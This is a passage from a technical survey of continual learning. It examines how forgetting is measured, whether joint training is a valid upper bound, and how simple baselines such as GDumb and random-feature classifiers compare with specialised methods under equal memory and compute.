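Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, disputed the conclusion itself. A probe can do fairly well on a task before the network has ever trained on it, because features from other tasks are useful too. They argued that forgetting should be measured against what the network gained from the task:

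relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose a task has five classes, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Output accuracy rises from 20% to 70% during training on the task and later falls to 25%, losing 45 of the 50 points gained, or 90%. Probe accuracy rises from 55% to 70% and later falls to 57%. That loss is only 13 points, but it is 87% of the 15 points gained.

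Their experiments on a sequence of 19 five-class image tasks followed this pattern. Except on the first few tasks, the features lost nearly everything they had gained, just as the outputs did. To find out why the features seemed to retain the first tasks, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. Its probe accuracy on the missing task ended up almost equal to that of the network that had trained on it, so the first network had kept only what the other tasks also taught.

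*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated the measurement on Split CIFAR-100 and likewise found that probe accuracy on the fifth task quickly fell back to its level before the network trained on that task. Davari's group and Hess's group report compatible numbers but disagree about the baseline. Absolute probe accuracy is the right measure of how useful the features are now, while relative forgetting is the right measure of whether training on a particular task left a lasting trace. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the field has no established definition of forgetting in features, which is why researchers keep proposing new measures.

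Probes have also been used to study classes that never appear together in training. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained a network on two MNIST tasks, first telling odd digits from even ones in clean images, then small digits from large ones in noisy images. They probed it on a combination of the two, telling odd from even in noisy images. To rule out forgetting, they saved a copy of the network after each task and gave the probe the features of both copies. The saved copies did better than the single sequentially trained network, but worse than a network that had continued training on both tasks together. They found a similar gap on standard image datasets divided at random into four parts. Replay recovered some of the benefit of seeing data together, whereas distillation only prevented forgetting. Two saved copies are not equivalent to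 one network with a perfect memory, although a separate check suggested that this made little difference. If the finding holds, a sequentially trained network can do worse than a jointly trained one even when it has forgotten nothing.

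## Joint training as the upper reference point

Nearly every continual learning paper reports the accuracy of a network trained on the data of all tasks at once, often under the name "upper bound". This joint-training figure gives a scale for the other scores, since 38% on a hundred-class test is poor if joint training reaches 90% and respectable if it reaches 50%. Researchers also treat the gap between a method's accuracy and the joint-training figure as the damage done by learning in stages, and they attribute most of it to forgetting. The figure does not always have one definite value, and a continual learner can sometimes exceed it, although both uses assume otherwise.

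### What "joint training" can mean

In offline joint training, a network starts from random weights and trains once on all the data. In incremental joint training, one network continues from its existing weights at each stage and trains on all the data received so far. The incremental version is arguably the fairer comparison, because a continual learner also has to build on old weights, and networks that train for a long time on changing data can become worse at learning (loss of plasticity). In their 2026 paper on seeing data together, Hess and colleagues found that offline joint training led the incremental version by less than a point in supervised training on CIFAR-100 (75.18% to 74.29%), but by almost seven points with one method that learns from unlabelled images (69.35% to 62.64%).

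Papers also differ in how long the joint network trains. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method scored 86% on rotated digits after a single pass through the data. Ordinary training on a shuffled mixture of the same tasks scored 83% after one pass and 89% after five, so the method beat the one-pass score but not the five-pass score. The one-pass score is the right reference if no learner can see the data more than once. If that limit applies only to the continual learner, the five-pass score is the better reference.

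Because the dataset grows during incremental joint training, researchers must also choose how much to train at each stage. If the network makes the same number of passes over the data at every stage, five equal stages take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of training, three times as much as a naive learner. If it gets the same number of weight updates at every stage, it trains as much as the naive learner but makes fewer passes as the dataset grows. Hess and colleagues used equal updates, so with four stages of CIFAR-100, their incremental joint network made about 100 passes over the first quarter of the data but about 25 over the full dataset in the last stage.

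Differences in tuning are harder to see from a results table. If researchers try many learning rates for their own method but only one for joint training, joint training accuracy will be too low, and their method will look closer to the upper reference point than it really is.

The joint baseline and the continual learning method may not use the same network. Van de Ven's group used essentially the same network throughout on Split MNIST, but Tran, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prompt-Based Continual Learning…*, gave their method extra components that the joint baseline lacked, and it scored well above its "upper bound".

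### The share of the gap closed

To compare results across benchmarks, one can place a method on a scale from the naive score (the floor) to the joint score:

share of the gap closed = (method − floor) / (joint − floor)

On class-incremental Split MNIST, van de Ven's group measured 88.79% for experience replay, 19.89% for naive training and 98.17% for joint training. Replay therefore closes 68.90 / 78.28, or 88% of the gap. On Split CIFAR-100 the three figures are 37.57%, 7.71% and 49.78%, and the share is 29.86 / 42.07, or 71%. The raw scores differ by 51 points, but most of that difference comes from the difficulty of the photographs. The same calculation for four methods gives:

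| Method | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 1% | 1% |
| LwF | 3% | 42% |
| Generative replay | 90% | 5% |
| Experience replay | 88% | 71% |

Measuring how much of the gap to joint training a method closes also helps when comparing versions of one dataset. Experience replay scored five points higher on domain-incremental Split MNIST than on the class-incremental version, but it closed 87% of the gap on the first and 88% on the second, so its higher raw score came from an easier test.

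The result is only as reliable as its two reference points. If the joint network on Split CIFAR-100 had been badly tuned and had scored 45% instead of 49.78%, replay's share would have risen from 71% to 80% with no change to replay. The share can also exceed 100%, as in the task-incremental version of Split CIFAR-100, where the highest score in the same study was 79.14% and joint training scored 78.78%.

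The choice of floor matters more when the model knows the task. In van de Ven's experiment, EWC scored 99.06% on task-incremental Split MNIST, with a floor of 84.32% and a ceiling of 99.67%, so it closed 96% of the gap. But de Haan's unprotected network, which had a different size and optimiser, scored 98.1% on the same kind of test. With a floor that high, EWC would have closed 61% of the gap.

Naive training is also an odd lower reference point for this test, since small separate networks, one per pair of digits, cannot forget and scored 99.57% in van de Ven's experiment. With their score as the lower reference point, the formula gives EWC (99.06 − 99.57) / (99.67 − 99.57), or about −510%. This result is useful only as a warning, because the denominator is 0.1 percentage points, or ten test images, and the uncertainty in the scores is about as large.

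Separate networks are not available as a floor in the class-incremental test, because nothing indicates which network to consult.

### When the best continual learner equals the joint learner

Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) proved in *The Ideal Continual Learner* that a learner that sees tasks in sequence can match one that sees them together if all the tasks have a common minimiser. A common minimiser is a setting of the weights that gives the lowest possible training error on every task.

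Their ideal learner doesn't settle on one solution to the first task. It keeps the whole set of weight settings that solve it, then looks within that set for the settings that do best on the second task, and so on:

K_t = the settings in K_{t−1} with the lowest error on task t

Here K_0 contains every possible setting. If some setting minimises the loss on every task, K_t contains exactly the settings that are optimal for each of the first t tasks, so the learner never forgets.

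Joint training arrives at the same set of parameter settings, those that are optimal for every task. It minimises the sum of the task errors, which can never be lower than the sum of each task's minimum error. Only a setting that is optimal for every task reaches that value. This holds for any weighting of the tasks, as long as every weight is positive.

For example, let a network have two weights, a and b, with error (a + b − 4)² on the first task and (a − 1)² on the second. Both errors are zero when a = 1 and b = 3.

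- Naive training from (0, 0) moves to (2, 2), which solves the first task. The second task changes only a, so training ends at (1, 2). Now a + b is 3, and the error on the first task has risen from 0 to 1.
- The ideal learner keeps the entire line a + b = 4 after the first task. It then moves along the line to (1, 3).
- Joint training minimises the sum of both errors and also finds (1, 3).

If the second task's error is instead (a + b − 6)², no setting of a and b solves both tasks. The ideal learner is confined to the line a + b = 4, where the second task's error is always 4, so it learns nothing from that task. Joint training compromises at a + b = 5, with an error of 1 on each task. If the first task counts three times as much, the compromise moves to a + b = 4.5. When tasks have no common minimiser, then, the ideal learner and the joint learner reach different solutions, and joint training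 gives neither task its best solution and depends on how the experimenter weights the tasks. Peng and colleagues give a linear example of this kind and describe the ideal learner as "obsessed with the past". They point out that several practical methods that block harmful weight updates also assume a common minimiser and can fail in the same way.

Large networks that can fit every training image come close to satisfying the assumption on Split MNIST, but this concerns only training error. For error on new data, Peng and colleagues prove that the ideal learner is close to optimal on every task if each task has many more examples than the model has weights. Van de Ven's Split MNIST network has about 480,000 weights and about 12,000 training images per task, so the guarantee is far too loose to explain any score on this benchmark.

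They also give what they believe is the first theoretical guarantee for replay. If a learner trains on the current task and a stored sample of each earlier one, its total expected error exceeds the best possible by at most a sum of terms, one per task. Each term shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so storing four times as many images would halve an old task's term. With 200 stored images per task instead of 12,000, that term is about eight times as large as in joint training. Replay's actual error may be lower than this limit.

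### How much a learner has to store

The ideal learner is a mathematical device. Nobody knows how to compute or store the set of all solutions for a deep network. Peng and colleagues nevertheless argue that a learner must keep at least this set or equivalent information. In the example above, a learner that stored only the point (2, 2) would have lost the information it needed to find (1, 3).

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, worked out how much memory this can take. Their learner passes once through k tasks, may draw as many examples as it likes from each, and must end with an error of at most ε on every one. They proved that for some families of classification rules it needs memory of at least the order of

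k · d · b / ε bits

where b is the number of bits in one example and d measures how rich the family of rules is. Learning a single task takes roughly d / ε examples, so the learner has to set aside about as much space as it would need to store a sufficient training set for every task. Learning five tasks takes about five times the memory of learning one, with no discount for learning them in sequence. This is true even though a single rule in the family fits all the tasks, which is the counterpart of the common minimiser above. A shared solution can exist and still be expensive to find in one pass.

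The proof uses a simplified case that resembles class-incremental learning. Each of the first k tasks contains only positive examples. The last task contains only negative ones, and they relate to just one of the earlier tasks. During the early tasks, the learner can't know which one that will be, so it must either keep details of all of them or memorise the long list of negatives at the end.

Repeated passes over the task sequence sharply reduce the memory needed. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes c passes and needs about (k/ε)^(2/c) · d · b bits, ignoring smaller factors. For five tasks and a 1% error, k/ε is 500. A single pass then needs at least on the order of 500 · d · b bits, while the algorithm needs about 22 · d · b with four passes and 3.5 · d · b with ten. This saving requires a learner that may use rules outside the original family, such as a vote among several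 rules from that family.

The lower bound is for the worst case, and handwritten digits are much easier. Experience replay closes 88% of the gap to joint training on Split MNIST with a buffer of 1,000 images, under 2% of the training set. The theorem does rule out a general-purpose method that matches joint training on every possible sequence with a fixed amount of memory.

### Tasks that harm each other

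*Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?* (Wu, Tran and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark on which continual learning usually beats joint training. Its five tasks are kinds of image distortion (cropping, flipping, changing the colours, adding noise and converting to grey) instead of groups of classes. In each task, the network sees unlabelled images and learns to produce similar features for two distorted versions of the same picture. The continual learner trains on the five tasks in sequence, with a distillation method to limit forgetting, while the joint learner trains on all five together for the same total number of epochs. A linear probe then measures how well the features support ordinary classification.

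The continual learner beat joint training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in all five task orders tested. On CIFAR-10 it scored between 52.24% and 60.90%, depending on the order, while the joint network scored 50.55%. On CIFAR-100 it scored between 26.47% and 33.77%, while the joint network scored 25.76%. On MNIST the scores differed by at most 0.12 points, too little to show that either method was better.

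The intermediate results suggest the cause is that adding a distortion can lower accuracy more in joint training than in continual learning. Joint training on the first four distortions (cropping, flipping, colour changes and noise) reached 59.57% on CIFAR-10, and adding the grey images cut this by nine points. The continual learner that trained on the grey images last lost less than half a point. Across all steps at which accuracy fell, the average drop was 3.14 points for the joint learner and 0.44 for the continual learner.

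Joint training could have avoided most of the loss by leaving out the grey images. On CIFAR-100 its four-distortion score was 33.98%, higher than any of the continual learner's final scores. So the experiment shows that training on all tasks together with equal weight can be a poor use of the data, but not that sequential training finds something no joint procedure could.

The result is compatible with the theorem by Peng and colleagues, who mention it as one side of a disagreement in the field. These tasks may have no common minimiser. Even if they had one, the theorem covers only the error that the network minimises, which is computed on unlabelled images, while the test measures classification.

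### Too few examples of the new classes

In few-shot class-incremental learning, the first task has plenty of data and later ones have almost none. A standard version on CIFAR-100 starts with 60 classes and adds the other 40 in eight stages, with five training images per new class. Joint training then has 500 images of each early class and five of each late one. A method that treats the two groups differently could handle this severe imbalance better than joint training does.

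Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Benchmark for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, re-ran eight methods under one protocol and found that standard joint training reached a final accuracy of 48.1%. Three of the eight methods beat it, the best being SAVC at 54.7%. The joint network correctly classified 78.8% of test images from the early classes and 1.9% of those from the late classes. Because 60 of the 100 classes are early, its average is 0.6 × 78.8 + 0.4 × 1.9, or about 48%, and a model that never predicted a late class would score almost the same.

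The researchers then added three techniques for imbalanced data: pasting pieces of rare-class images into images of common classes, correcting the output probabilities for class frequency, and changing the optimiser. Joint training with all three reached 55.3% overall, 70.5% on the early classes and 32.5% on the late ones.

| Dataset | Standard joint | Imbalance-aware joint | Best few-shot method |
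|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| *mini*ImageNet | 44.2 | 51.7 | 49.7 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 58.3 | 61.9 | 59.9 |

The bird dataset has only about 30 training images per early class, so the imbalance is milder and standard joint training does better relative to the other methods. Kim and colleagues present the improved version as a practical upper bound. But it beats the best method on CIFAR-100 by only 0.6 points, and they chose its three components by a random search over existing techniques. A wider search might well raise the bound again, so "upper bound" here means the best joint training recipe found so far.

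### Beating a joint baseline with a different model

KOPPA, a method from Tran's group, scored 97.82% on ten-task Split CIFAR-100, while joint training scored 89.30%. On ImageNet-R, a more varied set of 200 classes divided into 20 tasks, KOPPA scored 92.89% and joint training 77.13%. KOPPA adds small learned vectors (prompts) to a pre-trained image network. It also stores 100 feature vectors per task and uses them to train a second classifier to estimate which task an image comes from. KOPPA multiplies this estimate by the main classifier's score.

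Tran and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. First, their joint baseline differs in design from KOPPA because it fine-tunes the pre-trained network and a classification layer without prompts. Second, the joint model must learn to separate 100 classes at once, whereas KOPPA learns ten at a time and then infers the task. They report that KOPPA inferred the task correctly for every test image, so its final score was the average of ten easy ten-class tests.

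The first explanation is a good reason not to call the baseline an upper bound. The second is weaker, because KOPPA doesn't receive the task label and so has to solve the same 100-class problem as the joint model, in two steps instead of one. A joint model would benefit in the same way if it could identify the group of ten classes perfectly. KOPPA's perfect task identification is also surprising. If similar classes are scattered at random over ten tasks, the class most similar to a given class is in a different task about nine times out of ten, so one would expect most mistakes to cross task boundaries.

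Other results in the same paper suggest that 89.30% was a low upper reference. Two rival methods built on the same pre-trained network also exceeded it, scoring 92.20% and 93.02%. Nearly all of KOPPA's advantage over earlier prompt methods comes from its second classifier. Without it, KOPPA's accuracy fell to 86.28%, and adding it to one of the earlier methods raised accuracy from 86.25% to 96.88%. The natural reference would be a jointly trained model with the same prompts and second classifier, and the 89.30% figure is not a substitute for it.

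### The claim that frozen models reach joint accuracy

*Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (Momeni and Liu, 2025) claims that class-incremental learning has caught up with joint training and is ready for practical use. The claim is based on KLDA, a method that Momeni, Mazumder and Liu (2024) proposed in *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*.

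KLDA uses a foundation model, a large model pre-trained on general data, to turn each text or image into a list of features. It never trains this network, so learning new classes cannot make the network forget old ones. A fixed random transformation expands the features so that classes become easier to separate. For each new class, KLDA computes the average of its expanded features and updates one shared table of how the features vary together within classes. It then assigns each test item to a class with a standard statistical formula.

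The joint baseline is the same foundation model fine-tuned on all classes as a single task. On text, the stronger version of KLDA, which averages several copies, beat this baseline in seven of twelve comparisons and trailed by less than a point in the other five. On images, it matched the baseline on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of car models, but fell 1.3 to 1.5 points short on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 to 3.3 points short on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The claim in the title holds for the text datasets and half of the image datasets.

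KLDA's own joint version would be a pointless baseline. Its averages don't depend on the order in which classes arrive, so training on all the data at once would produce the same classifier. The experiments instead compare fine-tuning a pre-trained model with training a simple classifier on its fixed features, and they show that a simple classifier on good fixed features can match fine-tuning. The outcome may depend on how much data is available for fine-tuning. One of the text datasets has 10,000 training examples for 150 classes, about 67 each, while CIFAR-100, one of the datasets on which fine-tuning did better, has 500 per class.

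Momeni and Liu argue that a continual learner need not learn new features. If a foundation model lacks the features for some domain, they would first fine-tune it on a large dataset from that domain, outside the continual learning process. This removes the problem Split MNIST was built to study, in which a small network has to learn its features from a sequence of tasks.

### The gap that remains without forgetting

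In August 2026, Hess and colleagues concluded that a network that learns its own features in stages would not match joint training even if it forgot nothing, because some useful features only emerge when the network sees different data together. They call this the co-observation effect. A network tends to adopt the simplest features that solve its current task, so a feature that would help across two tasks may never form if neither task needs it alone.

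They compared four ways of training, always measuring the features with a linear probe trained on all the data:

- Naive sequential training gives the floor.
- The ensemble saves a copy of the sequentially trained network after every stage and gives the probe the features of all copies. Features learned at any stage remain available, so it cannot forget.
- Incremental joint training continues one network on all data so far.
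- Offline joint training starts afresh on everything.

The performance gap between naive training and the ensemble measures forgetting. The gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training measures the effect of co-observation, and the gap between incremental and offline joint training measures loss of plasticity.

In the previous section's experiment with clean and noisy MNIST digits, both kinds of joint training beat the ensemble, which beat naive training. In the second task, the network learned to cope with noise, but this ability didn't carry over to telling odd digits from even ones, which it had learned only on clean images. The ability did carry over when the network trained on both tasks together. The researchers designed this pair of tasks to produce the effect, so the experiment only shows that the effect is possible.

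For a more general test, they randomly divided CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes of larger photographs, into four chunks with the same mixture of classes. There are no new classes and no shift in the data, and each chunk is just a quarter of the same dataset. They used ordinary supervised training and, on ImageNet-100, two methods that learn from unlabelled images (Barlow Twins and I-JEPA). Probe accuracy after the fourth chunk, in per cent, was:

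| Training | Naive | Ensemble | Incremental joint | Offline joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, CIFAR-100 | 64.64 | 70.39 | 74.29 | 75.18 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-100 | 78.27 | 80.55 | 82.75 | 83.68 |
| Barlow Twins, ImageNet-100 | 69.25 | 71.25 | 73.50 | 76.42 |
| I-JEPA, ImageNet-100 | 53.83 | 59.82 | 62.64 | 69.35 |

The ensemble scored 2.2 to 3.9 points below incremental joint training in every row. On CIFAR-100 it closed only 55% of the gap between naive and offline joint training, although it had forgotten nothing. A method that closes 55% of such a gap may therefore have no forgetting left to fix. The gap also persisted with ImageNet-100 divided into eight and twelve chunks.

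The ensemble has four times as many features as a single network, which should give it an advantage. Compressing them to the original number made no difference in supervised training, helped slightly with Barlow Twins and lowered the result by a point with I-JEPA. In all cases the result stayed below incremental joint training.

Matching the number of updates does not fully rule out that some of the gap is ordinary overfitting to small chunks. On CIFAR-100, the sequential network passes about 100 times over each chunk of 12,500 images, while the incremental joint network passes fewer times over a larger and more varied set. Hess's group might reply that this is the same phenomenon, since training separately means training on small chunks.

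The researchers then tested whether replay restores the benefit of seeing data together. They stored 1,250, 6,250 or 12,500 images from each earlier chunk of ImageNet-100, or roughly 3%, 15% and 30% of the dataset by the last stage:

| | Supervised | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 3% | 79.41 | 69.68 | 54.79 |
| Replay, 15% | 80.55 | 71.63 | 56.59 |
| Replay, 30% | 81.27 | 72.59 | 60.21 |
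| Ensemble | 80.55 | 71.25 | 59.82 |
| Incremental joint | 82.75 | 73.50 | 62.64 |

Hess and colleagues say that a 15% buffer roughly matches the ensemble, and that a 30% buffer passes it and closes half of the remaining gap, but their figures vary by training method. The 30% buffer closes about a third of the gap in supervised training, 60% with Barlow Twins and 14% with I-JEPA, where the gain over the ensemble is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. With I-JEPA, the 15% buffer is still three points below the ensemble. Distillation, which stores no images, scored near the ensemble in the two settings where they tried it (79.93% in supervised training and 72.07% with Barlow Twins). This fits their view that distillation preserves old knowledge without creating the missing shared features. The evidence that replay does more is reasonably good for large buffers with two of the three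 training methods. Small buffers, the kind most benchmarks allow, didn't even make up for forgetting.

The researchers state three limits. The compressed ensemble only approximates an ideal single network that never forgets. They used the same schedule for joint and separate training instead of the best one for each, so other optimisers might reduce forgetting or preserve plasticity better, though they expect the co-observation gap to remain. All the experiments use image datasets of moderate size, so the gap could shrink or grow in models with billions of weights. The researchers don't claim that the gap is as large as forgetting in general, and they expect it to matter little for methods that leave a pre-trained network frozen, like KLDA, because those methods learn no new features.

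## Comparisons with simple baselines under equal memory and compute

Naive sequential training and joint training give a benchmark's lower and upper reference scores, but neither shows whether the benchmark rewards what is distinctive about continual learning methods. Several groups have tested this with baselines that do almost nothing specific to continual learning, such as an ordinary optimiser, a network retrained from scratch on a few stored images, or a classifier on fixed features. These baselines often score higher than the continual learning methods. A fair comparison gives every method the same memory and computing time, but many published tables don't meet that condition.

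### A different optimiser, a plain penalty and plain replay

Hsu and colleagues ran all three versions of Split MNIST on one network and included three simple baselines. The first changes only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, from the usual Adam to Adagrad. Adagrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients, so a weight that earlier tasks used heavily moves less in later ones. The second, L2 regularisation, is EWC with every importance value set to one, so it penalises every weight equally for moving away from its old value. The third is experience replay in its simplest form, with randomly chosen stored images making up half of each training batch.

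Hsu's group gave replay as much memory as SI and online EWC, a variant of EWC that keeps a single running penalty. Both store two extra numbers per weight, its old value and its importance, or about 1.14 million numbers for this network. The same space holds about 1,100 digit images if each pixel takes four bytes, as a weight does, or 4,400 if each pixel takes one byte. The final average accuracies, in per cent, were:

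| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training, Adam | 93.46 | 55.16 | 19.71 |
| Naive training, Adagrad | 98.06 | 58.08 | 19.82 |
| L2 regularisation | 98.18 | 66.00 | 22.52 |
| Online EWC | 98.04 | 57.33 | 19.77 |
| SI | 98.56 | 64.76 | 19.67 |
| Generative replay | 99.47 | 95.74 | 91.24 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 98.42 | 96.16 | 92.20 |
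| Experience replay, 1,100 images | 99.40 | 95.16 | 90.78 |
| Experience replay, 4,400 images | 99.57 | 97.11 | 95.59 |
| Joint training | 99.52 | 98.59 | 97.53 |

Switching from Adam to Adagrad raised the task-incremental score by 4.6 points, about as much as online EWC did, and Adagrad doesn't require information about where one task ends and the next begins. L2 did at least as well as online EWC in every column, so estimating each weight's importance gave no benefit on this benchmark. Storing pixels in one byte instead of four raised replay's class-incremental score by almost five points, more than the gap between plain replay and either of the two specialised memory methods.

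The importance values do matter on other benchmarks. On class-incremental Permuted MNIST, SI scored 58.52%, Adagrad 29.09% and L2 13.92%. Hsu et al. also built a sequence of 78 two-class tasks from five datasets and told the model which task it was doing. Adagrad scored 77.85%, Adam 58.05% and online EWC, at its best setting, 82.06%. The simple baselines come close to the specialised methods on Split MNIST, but fall further behind when the sequence is long or there are many outputs.

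### GDumb: retraining from scratch on the buffer

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020), in *GDumb*, removed continual training altogether. The name stands for "greedy sampler and dumb learner". Given room for k images, the method works like this:

1. When an image arrives, compare the number of stored images of its class with k divided by the number of classes seen so far.
2. If the class is new or below that share, store the image. If the memory is full, first delete a random image from the class that has the most.
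3. Otherwise discard the image.
4. When someone asks for predictions, create a new network with random weights and train it on the stored images alone.

With a memory of k = 500 images on Split MNIST, GDumb stores 250 zeros and 250 ones after the first task, 125 images of each of four digits after the second, and 50 of each digit at the end. The network trains only on the images in memory. In a task-incremental test, GDumb chooses only among the digits in the given task.

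Prabhu, Torr and Dokania used the same training settings everywhere and tuned nothing. In the following class-incremental tests the rival methods could use each new image only once unless they stored it:

| Benchmark | Stored images | GDumb | Experience replay | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 500 | 91.9 | 82.1 | 87.6 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 200 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 29.8 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 500 | 45.8 | 33.1 | 40.0 |
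| Split CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 61.3 | 41.3 | 49.3 |

GDumb is a useful baseline because its score measures what training on the buffer alone achieves. A method that scores lower with the same buffer has either failed to learn anything useful from the images it saw but did not store, or forgotten what it learned from them.

GDumb reached 97.8% on class-incremental Split MNIST with 4,400 stored images, in a comparison that allowed competing methods unlimited passes over the data. This is about the same as the 97.53% that Hsu's group measured for joint training. Using scores from Hsu's group, the paper reports a lead of more than five points over the other memory-based methods it names. Its table omits the group's 95.59% for plain replay with the same number of stored images, which GDumb beats by about two points.

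The most damaging result for Split MNIST is in the paper's supplement, where Prabhu, Torr and Dokania cut the buffer to 250 images, switched to a smaller convolutional network and still scored 97.2%. If 25 examples of each digit are enough to come within a point or so of joint training, a learner can do well on the benchmark while retaining very little.

GDumb loses to other methods on harder data when they have time to learn from it. On CIFAR-100 split into twenty tasks, with 2,000 stored images and repeated passes allowed, its final accuracy was 24.1%, against 42.9% for iCaRL and 46.9% for BiC, a method that corrects the output layer's bias towards recent classes. GDumb trains on 20 images per class and discards the other 480, from which the other methods evidently retain a good deal of useful information.

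When the benchmark instead started with 50 classes and added the rest one at a time, GDumb's average incremental accuracy was 58.4%, against 47.1% for BiC and 44.2% for iCaRL. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania suggest that BiC and iCaRL depend on having few tasks with many classes each. That may be right, but GDumb's score is puzzling, since it scored only 24.1% on all 100 classes earlier with the same buffer of 20 images per class. The initial training on 50 classes presumably helped it too.

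### Frozen networks and classes that are not new

Many recent methods start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how well such a network performs without further training. They passed every training image through a frozen vision transformer, averaged the features for each class, and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. As with KLDA, adding a new class does not change the old averages.

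Their main rival was L2P, a prompt method built on the same pre-trained network. Neither method stored images:

| Benchmark | Nearest class mean | L2P | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100, ten tasks | 83.70 | 83.83 | 90.85 |
| Five datasets in sequence | 79.84 | 81.14 | 93.93 |
| Split ImageNet-R, ten tasks | 55.56 | 61.57 | 79.13 |
| CORe50 (domain-incremental) | 83.23 | 78.33 | – |

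On Split CIFAR-100 the baseline also beat experience replay with 50 stored images per class (82.53%). As a control, Janson's group put an ordinary output layer on the same frozen network and trained only that layer, task after task. Accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 was 17.72%. Because the features were frozen, the entire loss of accuracy occurred in the last layer, and replacing that layer with a list of averages prevented it.

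*Simpler is Better* (Pelosin, 2022) proposed a similar baseline, which keeps a few kilobytes of class prototypes, and raised the same doubts about the datasets and the use of pre-training.

Some benchmark classes also appear in the pre-training data. CIFAR-100 includes lions, tractors and mushrooms, which a benchmark presents as new when their task arrives. They are also ImageNet categories, so the network has already learned from labelled photographs to tell them apart, and it only has to attach names to groups that its features already separate. All 200 classes in ImageNet-R come from ImageNet, but they are shown in styles such as cartoons, graffiti and origami. The frozen baseline did worst there, 24 points below joint training, so shared classes only partly explain the baseline's results. It also depends on the images looking like those in the pre-training set. Janson and colleagues asked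 for benchmarks that differ sufficiently from the pre-training data.

Momeni and Liu's 2025 paper on matching joint training accepts the frozen model as the normal starting point, which makes overlap an advantage rather than a flaw. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) instead treats relying on such a model as a loss of generality. It reports that nearest-class-mean classification on an ImageNet-trained network slightly beat DSDM, a published continual learning method, on CIFAR-10 and clearly beat it on CORe50, though DSDM won on CIFAR-100 with the same features. It then tries to construct a case in which the pre-trained features themselves prevent correct classification. The 2026 experiments by Hess and colleagues on seeing data together avoid the problem because their networks learn their own features from the benchmark data.

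### Random features

A frozen network still contains knowledge that somebody trained into it. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, replaced it with features that contain none. Their baseline, RanDumb, computes 25,000 features from the raw pixels, each a cosine or sine of a random weighted sum, and never changes the random weights. From there it works much like KLDA, with an average μ_i of the features for each class i and a shared table S of how they vary. A test image x with features φ(x) goes to the class that minimises

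(φ(x) − μ_i)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_i)

This is a distance that discounts directions in which the features vary a lot anyway. RanDumb sees each image once and stores none.

The hardest test presented one class per task and allowed a single pass through the data. The replay row below uses 500 stored images, and PEC was the best earlier method that stores none:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | *mini*ImageNet |
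|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| Linear classifier on raw pixels | 88.0 | 41.4 | 18.8 | 12.9 |
| PEC | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| RanDumb | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| Joint training, one pass | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

Even the linear classifier on raw pixels beat a deep network with replay on all four datasets. The deep networks in this test apparently learned worse features than random ones.

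Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are too constrained to show whether a method can learn good features, and the joint training row supports this. A network trained jointly for a single pass reaches 33% on CIFAR-100, while Hess's group got about 75% from features trained jointly for much longer, so RanDumb's accuracy is close to that of a weak reference. The paper also states that RanDumb recovers 70 to 90% of the gap to joint training, but these figures are ratios of the two accuracies, not shares of the gap. If the gap is measured from the naive floor, as in the previous section, RanDumb closes 71% of it on CIFAR-10, 86% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on *mini*ImageNet, so the correction is small.

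RanDumb's advantage shrinks as buffers grow. With 1,000 stored images on CIFAR-10, GDumb scored 61.2% and RanDumb 55.6%. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues limit their claim to single-pass learning with few stored images and offer no theory of why the trained features are so poor.

### Equal computing time

Most benchmarks limit how many old images a method may keep but not how long it may train. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, limited computation instead of storage, because computation costs companies far more. They estimated that storing all of CLEAR, a large benchmark of photographs, costs a few cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100.

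*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning: What Does Matter?* (Prabhu et al., 2023) let every method keep all past data but fixed the amount of training at each of 20 steps. On a 2,000-class version of ImageNet, each step allowed 400 iterations of 1,500 images, enough to go through a quarter to a half of the accumulated data. The "Naive" baseline is experience replay with an unlimited buffer and class-balanced sampling, not naive sequential training.

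Methods that need more computation per iteration got fewer iterations. One iteration has a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as much computation. Distillation needs another forward pass through the old network, so distillation methods got two thirds of the baseline's iterations, 267 instead of 400. Methods that search the memory for the most useful images got half, because they run three candidates through the network for every image they train on.

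The allowance for distillation looks slightly too strict. If a forward pass takes a third as much compute as an ordinary iteration, as assumed for the search methods, a distillation iteration takes 4/3 as much, and equal compute would allow 300 iterations. The 33 extra iterations could matter where the results are close.

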